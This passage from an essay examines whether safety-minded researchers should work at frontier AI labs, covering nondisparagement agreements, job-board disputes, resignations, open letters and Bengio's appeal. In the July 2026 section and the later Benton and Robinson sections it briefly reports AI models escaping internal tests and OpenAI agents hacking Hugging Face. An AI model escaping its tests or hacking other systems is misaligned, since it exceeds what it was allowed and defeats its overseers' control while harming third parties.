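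Other commenters argued about blame. One said it was a real breach of trust to sign such a contract and then move into a policy or leadership job without disclosing it. Another wanted evidence that the contract had changed what someone said, such as a bland public statement about OpenAI from a person who turned out to know something damaging. Someone replied that outsiders would rarely get such evidence, because silence under a contract looks the same as sincere silence. This seems to be a good reason for officials to disclose their obligations, but a weaker reason to condemn individuals, since signers could not mention the agreement without breaching it until OpenAI released them.

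Piper then commented that she was quite confident OpenAI had released people widely. About half a dozen former employees she had interviewed before the releases had all told her they were now free, and many others had since confirmed the same. Apart from people with mutual agreements, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email. People who had left earlier did not always receive it but could get released by asking. Her contacts were not a random sample, but she thought anyone OpenAI had left out would probably have contacted her anonymously. Hilton suggested ordinary reasons why so few had announced their release, including lingering legal uncertainty, reluctance to join a public controversy and no wish to criticize OpenAI in the first place.

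After Piper's comment, the list was better evidence about the past than about current obligations. Aysja's demand was narrower than the usual complicity argument. It treated an undisclosed duty to a lab as a conflict of interest, and a former employee could meet the demand by publicly confirming that they had no such duty.

### What the letter's signatories left out

In Platformer, Casey Newton made a related complaint about people who had chosen to speak, the signatories of the Right to Warn letter. He wrote that anyone hoping for dramatic allegations would be disappointed. The one specific complaint Kokotajlo made to the New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Newton wanted the signatories to connect their general fears to particular products and decisions, and to describe what safe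 development would look like in practice. He preferred the 165-page essay on the path to superintelligence that Aschenbrenner published the same day.

CASMI, a research center at Northwestern University, published a harsher commentary, *The open letter a disappointing focus on legalities over critical issues*. It argued that the former employees should speak up immediately instead of asking for protection first. It added that they were smart people and could always write books if OpenAI took their money.

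Both complaints give too little weight to the confidentiality agreements. OpenAI had released most former employees from the nondisparagement clause by then, so they could call the company reckless, and Kokotajlo did. But they still could not reveal internal test results or launch decisions, the kind of detail Newton wanted. He acknowledged that this might explain why the charges lacked detail. Still, an employee with damaging evidence and one with only general unease could have signed the same letter, and readers had no way to tell them apart. Newton called the letter a Rorschach test. People already worried about AI would be glad that insiders shared their fears, while skeptics would see one more warning without evidence.

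### The job board dispute

In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, posted to the EA Forum on July 3, 2024, Raemon argued that OpenAI had broken its promise of computing power to the Superalignment team, silenced former staff and misled its own board. An earlier group of safety researchers had left without much public criticism, but Raemon considered their silence only weak evidence in OpenAI's favor because most of them had probably signed a non-disparagement agreement. Raemon concluded that OpenAI no longer deserved the benefit of the doubt and now had to prove that good people should join.

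Raemon accepted that some people might be right to work at OpenAI, but they would need a clear plan, good judgment about which research really helped safety, and the strength to keep their own views under pressure from colleagues and managers. Raemon thought that very few people had these qualities and that those who did would not find the job through a public listing. Raemon also left open continued contact and trade with OpenAI, and discussed how the company might return to good standing, though almost nothing short of Altman's departure seemed convincing to Raemon.

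Conor Barnes, who ran the board, replied that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI to prioritize preventing an AI catastrophe. But he said the board recommended particular jobs and did not endorse employers. Since the news in May, the only OpenAI roles it had listed were in safety and information security. He thought security staff could do good whatever their managers' intentions, because even a reckless company should keep its models from being stolen. He thought safety researchers could also do important work, even if they had little power inside the company.

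Raemon and Conor Barnes disagreed most about whether to believe the job descriptions. Raemon thought there was a 60% chance that one advertised alignment role was really capabilities work, and asked how the job board would notice if OpenAI relabeled such jobs. Barnes did not expect the descriptions to be outright lies. He said he would reconsider a team if it published no relevant safety research within about a year or if its stated goal became less focused on safety. The first test is reasonable, but it would take about a year to catch a misleading advertisement, and anyone hired through it would have spent that year working for OpenAI.

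A commenter called Elizabeth asked who would do good work at OpenAI but needed 80,000 Hours to tell them the company was hiring. She argued that listing such a famous employer mainly lent it the charity's good name. Jeff Kaufman, who defended listing useful jobs at bad organizations, conceded that he wasn't sure anyone would make a better decision because of this particular listing. Security specialists were a possible exception, since they might not otherwise think of applying.

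The board kept the OpenAI jobs but changed the accompanying text. On July 5 it added that it did not necessarily recommend other positions at the company. By August 8 it had changed "recommended" to "posted" in describing opportunities there, and it mentioned concerns about OpenAI's personnel practices. Its notes on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now directed readers to "concerns about doing harm" at such companies, not just "considerations". Raemon called this an improvement but still disagreed with the board about the listings.

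Other critics wanted to go much further. Geoffrey Miller, commenting on Raemon's post, argued that a decade of trying to influence labs from inside had failed and that effective altruists should morally stigmatize any work in the AI industry. Later that year, Remmelt Ellen wrote that safety researchers could no longer claim to improve OpenAI from within, and called for outside pressure through lawsuits, complaints to regulators and public criticism. He hoped to force the company to shrink, which he thought could set off a wider crash in AI investment. A person could support Raemon's demand to stop giving OpenAI free help with recruitment and still respect a friend who worked there, but Miller's proposal left much less room for that.

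### The same resignations as evidence for both sides

Soon after Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, an EA Forum user asked if it wasn't better to have more safety-conscious people there, even if the company had gone wrong. Another replied that the people who quit had surely considered this, and that this made their decision alarming. A third asked whether the first user's argument meant that they should have stayed.

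The resignations support the ally argument's claim that lab employees can provide information outsiders lack. Outsiders learned from Leike, Superalignment's head, that the team lacked computing power, and from former employees' documents how the exit agreements worked. But the insiders' limited influence supports the complicity argument. Leike was an executive whose team OpenAI had publicly promised resources, and he still could not get the computing power it needed. A junior researcher would probably have had even less influence.

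These conclusions are compatible, because an employee who can't change a company may still learn things the public should know. Leike seems to have believed that insiders could do more than observe, since in the farewell quoted in *OpenAI Exodus* he told his remaining colleagues that they could change OpenAI's culture and that he was counting on them. Raemon admitted that Leike and Kokotajlo might not want everyone else to leave.

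Resignations are also a biased sample, since a researcher who quietly persuades a manager to delay a launch makes no news. The number of departures is hard to interpret too. Mowshowitz asked three chatbots to name the ten most important people in OpenAI's safety work, past or present, and found that over 70% of those named had left. A reader asked one of the chatbots the same question about people who had advanced the company's capabilities, and 60% of them had left. Chatbot rankings are a crude measure, but OpenAI was evidently losing many prominent people in both safety and capabilities.

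The resignations do not show how outsiders should treat lab employees, because Leike and Kokotajlo said they left because of what they had seen at OpenAI, not because of friends' disapproval or encouragement.

Two other EA Forum users argued about whether the chance of whistleblowing justified taking a capabilities job. One, a former News Corp whistleblower, called the experience extremely difficult and expected far more recruits to adopt the company's views than to expose it. The other replied that OpenAI employees had already exposed bad behavior, and that one whistleblower did more good than several converts did harm. The second user also feared that social pressure would drive out the most worried employees first. Neither could say how many people had joined a lab intending to watch it critically and had slowly stopped. Those people are much harder to count than the successes of 2024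 because they don't publish resignation letters.

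## Employees who spoke out or resigned in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge to let them file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Musk accused OpenAI of betraying the nonprofit mission he had helped establish, and the former employees, who included Kokotajlo, Saunders and Hilton, made much the same complaint. The most specific allegation in Goldman (2025), *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, comes from Todor Markov, who had moved to Anthropic. In a declaration to the court, Markov said Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the exit agreements. He also called OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to putting safety first, a "smoke screen" for attracting idealists.

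The remark about the charter is an opinion, but the accusation against Altman concerns what he told staff, which outsiders could not have known. Markov therefore counts as a whistleblower if his account is accurate. OpenAI did not respond to the accusation directly, but said that its nonprofit would remain and that some of the twelve now worked at Anthropic. Markov worked for a rival, but much of his savings was in OpenAI equity, and he stood to lose money if Musk won. The filing supports the argument that lab employees can be allies, because only people who had worked at OpenAI could have given this evidence. But all twelve had already left, so it is little evidence of what employees can achieve by staying.

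### Advice to refuse lab jobs, and calls for shame

Software engineers often asked Joe Rogero, an AI safety advocate, whether they should work at a frontier lab. He always said no, and in 2025 he published his reasons. He expected most safety work at labs to help or excuse the building of more powerful models. He sympathized with the idea of having someone inside who could sound the alarm, but he doubted that a new recruit would be that person. He argued that labs worried about leaks would share their most important secrets only with senior staff, some of whom already said in private that they would speak up if they saw imminent danger.

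Rogero also thought that most people can blow the whistle only once. A company that can't legally fire them can still move them away from sensitive work. They therefore have a reason to wait for better evidence, and may wait too long. Evidence that alarms an expert may also fail to convince a politician. These are good reasons not to join a lab in order to expose it, but weaker reasons for a senior researcher to leave one, though Rogero advised people already at labs to move on too.

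Geoffrey Miller, who had wanted effective altruists to stigmatize AI work since at least 2024, repeated the demand in 2025 in much harsher language, urging advocates to denounce lab employees, including safety staff, as "traitors to our species". He argued that nobody would believe advocates who stayed friendly with lab staff while saying that the labs threatened everyone's children. After months of shame and ostracism, advocates would offer employees redemption if they blew the whistle on their former employers and joined the campaign against superintelligence. Miller thus expected stigma to produce the disclosures that supporters of the ally argument hoped to get through goodwill.

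One commenter was willing to call the work evil but not the people doing it, because calling people evil makes it harder for them to change their minds gradually. Another, who had protested outside lab offices, wanted practical advice on holding a firm moral position without losing every friend in the industry. The discussion then turned to Adolf Eichmann, who organized the deportation of Jews in the Holocaust. An alignment researcher at OpenAI, much of whose extended family had died in the Holocaust, called the comparison abhorrent. The researcher was open to talking with people who disagreed, but said the thread gave no motivation to deal with those who made Nazi comparisons. This rare direct report from someone Miller wanted to shame counts against his prediction, though it is one person's response to an extreme insult, and milder disapproval might have a different effect.

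### Should safety staff publicly support a ban?

Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau, who writes as Ishual, proposed a more conditional kind of disapproval in 2025. Their post was about people who join labs to reduce the risk of extinction and would privately prefer a ban on AGI to the current race. They wanted such people to say so publicly, and those with influence to make sure their lab did not punish anyone for it. They wanted other members of the community to praise employees who spoke out and be "deeply skeptical of the motives" of those who joined and kept quiet. They argued that countries will not agree to stop unless it becomes widely known that many experts want them to, and that silence also provides cover for people who mainly want an interesting, well-paid job.

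Several employees answered in the comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI repeated that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe "seems really bad", and that he wished everyone could coordinate not to. Someone working on capabilities at Anthropic went further, saying a worldwide moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement. This person thought their own work was probably good on balance because it gave Anthropic more influence, but considered the acceleration it caused a downside. Another commenter opposed a ban but wanted OpenAI to be a place where Gao could speak freely.

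Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind declined because he thought a ban was politically unrealistic, and that a public call for one would either go unnoticed or irritate the people he was trying to influence. He explained that companies let employees talk to journalists or appear on podcasts partly because they trust them to avoid embarrassing headlines, and that press offices often require the right to edit a podcast. A researcher who caused trouble would probably lose that permission, he said, and senior managers might begin to see safety staff as "radical troublemakers".

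Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied that politicians treat lab researchers' silence as a sign that the race is acceptable. He thought that if a lab withdrew someone's permission to speak because of a passing remark that the situation was crazy, that person should probably work elsewhere. A former OpenAI researcher agreed and remembered feeling a "vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, even when leaving the company would hardly have mattered to them.

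Both camps can use Nanda's account. If he is right, a quiet employee may have more influence over a lab than a loud one, but the public gets a misleading impression of what the lab's researchers think. Social pressure could distort that impression in the other direction. One commenter predicted that if the proposed norm caught on, people would feel pushed to make statements more extreme than their beliefs. If employees spoke out to keep their friends, outsiders would find their statements as hard to interpret as the silence of employees protecting their equity.

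Joe Carlsmith came close to meeting Bagiński and Buteau's conditions when he moved to Anthropic that November. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he explained that he would help design the character of Claude, the company's AI model. He believed that companies like Anthropic had a significant chance of destroying humanity's future, and he supported restraint in developing more capable AI. But he thought, with some uncertainty, that this job might be his best way to reduce the danger. Holly Elmore, the founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, answered "Sellout" on Twitter and called his explanation "grade A cope".

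Elmore objected to the move itself, so no explanation was likely to satisfy her. Carlsmith planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave, or see his Anthropic equity lose value, but he admitted that his incentives might still be distorted. A reader asked why he would accept equity at all in a job that might one day require him to conclude that Anthropic should stop training a model. Carlsmith also showed the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, though he said he spoke only for himself. The post explained why he was moving and disclosed no wrongdoing, so it supports the ally argument only as a promise about his future conduct.

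### The July 2026 letter

In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped internal tests and hacked other companies. Late that month, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a public statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Because competition makes it hard for any one company or country to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

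Andrew Trask compared an early list of signatories with staff numbers on LinkedIn and estimated that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees (546 people), 3.3% of OpenAI's (350) and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's (199) had signed, or about 4% across the three companies. Mowshowitz thought the share was much higher among well-known researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jan Leike, who by then worked at Anthropic.

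The four people then working at OpenAI who signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024 did so anonymously. Two years later, hundreds of their colleagues publicly signed another letter, at much less risk. The 2024 signers asked companies to give up some of their power over employees, while the 2026 signers asked the government for something the companies also wanted. Anthropic said that its own research, published the month before, pointed to the same need. There is no evidence that managers forced anyone to sign, since more than 90% of Anthropic's staff did not, but signing a statement that the chief executive also signed shows little about what an employee would say against the company's wishes.

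The comments that individual signatories added are better evidence. OpenAI wrote only that AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. Gao wrote of a "deadly race" and said people had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. His OpenAI colleague Micah Carroll said the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

Soares called the letter progress but "a far cry from real candor". He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, officials would close it at once, and its engineers would not begin a joint statement by praising better commutes. He complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's hacking incidents or the end of humanity. He wanted the signatories to say that society may need to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz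 preferred Soares's wording but thought the word "stop" would have lost the letter many signatures. He considered the vagueness deliberate and correct.

Nanda predicted in 2025 that no more than about 50 lab employees would publicly ask governments to shut down every lab. He signed the July letter, but it doesn't prove him wrong, because its request was far weaker. The letter revealed no hidden incident or document, so its signatories were dissenters rather than whistleblowers. A reader of Mowshowitz's post who sometimes speaks to policymakers said that such public signals make it politically easier for officials to act. Another reader doubted that the letter would change US policy, arguing that employees' letters work best when they put pressure on the signatories' own managers. The letter supports the ally argument insofar as people who stayed at labs made their worries public, but its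 careful wording suggests how much they may have to leave out to gain their employers' support.

### Coxon's resignation and the colleagues who agreed with him

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026, after three years of research on training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* adds that he considered both companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide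 alone to build such systems.

Axios' *Scoop* calls Coxon a whistleblower, but in the sense used here he was a dissenter. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, though he feared that the race would eventually force it to. He left after four months, two months before any of his equity vested. Unlike Kokotajlo, who had risked equity he had already earned, Coxon gave up equity he had yet to earn. It may still have been worth a great deal, because Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Coxon kept his equity in OpenAI.

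In an interview reprinted by The Bhutanese, Coxon said he had discussed his decision with many of his colleagues and found broad agreement that the industry's path was dangerous. He said they kept their jobs out of a feeling of "almost resignation", because they believed that the race would continue whatever they did and that they could only make their own work as safe as possible. If he is right, critics who tell lab employees that their work is dangerous are mostly telling them what they already believe. These employees might be more likely to leave if someone persuaded them that leaving would make a difference.

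Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with Coxon and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried, and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

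Hubinger's estimate was an opinion, and a fairly ordinary one. Nolan notes that machine learning researchers surveyed in 2022 typically gave a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad from losing control of AI. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan and Marks's statement that concern rose with seniority were closer to disclosures, because both men were describing their own company. Neither man released documents or revealed a hidden incident, and the hacks Marks mentioned were already public. Even so, they did what Rogero had thought risky and Nanda had thought unwise. Soares had argued in 2025 that Anthropic employees could speak bluntly and stay at the company, and he named Hubinger as his example.

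Their posts also drew new criticism. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the writer Cal Newport found the colleagues' agreement more shocking than the resignation. Someone who accepts the complicity argument can reasonably ask why a person who sees a one in ten chance of extinction keeps working for a company with no plan to prevent it. Hubinger and Marks could answer that the public took Coxon more seriously because they confirmed what he wrote while still working there.

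The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Hubinger's support with getting Congress to pay attention this time. It connects the episode to a bill from Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune that would let federal regulators require safety tests and block catastrophically dangerous models. But the article appeared within a week of Coxon's post, and senators from both parties would probably have needed longer than that to agree on a bill. The summer's hacking incidents had also made people more receptive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that others had said much the same before.

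Coxon's post drew more than 115 million views within days. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that he would testify before the City Council on October 5 at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin, who had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward. Rogero had warned that newcomers would lack access to important secrets. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and revealed no secrets, yet he reached far more people than the better-placed insiders of 2024 had.

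### Benton and Robinson

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's post became famous. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, he said he was joining METR, the evaluation group founded by Beth Barnes, and that Coxon's resignation had made him want to say more about his reasons for leaving. He wrote that many of his former colleagues were "terrified" of the systems they were building and felt trapped between leaving their work to less conscientious people and taking part in enormous harm. He thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as the one in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

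Benton disclosed no new incident, so he too was a dissenter. He worried that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever finding out, and wanted companies to report accidents and near misses and submit to independent assessment. Insiders would then no longer be the only people able to warn the public. His departure gives some support to the complicity argument, but he took what he had learned at Anthropic to an organization that checks AI companies. He also evidently felt free to criticize his former employer openly, which partly answers the worry about evaluators who once worked at labs.

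David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years at the company. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) describes the essay he published in The Atlantic on October 3. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that the company's habit of releasing products and fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic failures", which he argued were growing as systems became more capable. OpenAI replied that it continued to improve its safety measures.

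Robinson's complaint was a judgment about culture, supported by public events such as the Hugging Face breach. Both sides of the debate over stigmatizing lab work can cite it. Ellen had argued in 2024 that a visible safety team helps a lab reassure its customers, and readers may wonder whether Robinson's reports made OpenAI look more careful than it was. But few outsiders could have judged the company's launches with as much authority.

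Bot Mutiny also mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The dismissals have no known connection to Robinson's departure. Together with Aschenbrenner's firing in 2024, they suggest that OpenAI tolerates criticism more readily than suspected leaks, though outsiders can't tell what the three researchers did. Several other people had left the company that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, and Joshua Achiam, who had criticized the Right to Warn letter. As in 2024, a departure alone is little evidence that someone was unhappy with the company's safety work.

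### Bengio's appeal

On October 8, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published an open letter to AI researchers, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*. He admitted that he had once avoided thinking that his work could do harm because he wanted to keep doing it. He wrote that he did not mean "to pass judgement" on people who stay at the labs. He said they had real reasons to stay, above all that employees had "vastly more information and resources" than the public to bring about change.

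He asked employees to consider honestly whether they wanted to take part in an effort that might push humanity "towards the brink". He argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He quoted Coxon's description of fatalism among lab staff and answered that they did have a choice. He also rejected the argument that a company must reach self-improving AI first because its rivals, or China, would handle it worse.

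Bengio revealed nothing new about the labs. He accepted the ally argument's claim that insiders know more than the public, but still concluded that people who truly prioritize safety should leave. He was also recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, and wrote that it and similar groups needed time and people. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero. Bengio therefore had an interest in researchers leaving the labs, but he could also offer them somewhere to go. Miller wanted many of the same people to quit, but an employee who turned Bengio down would have no reason to stop talking to him.
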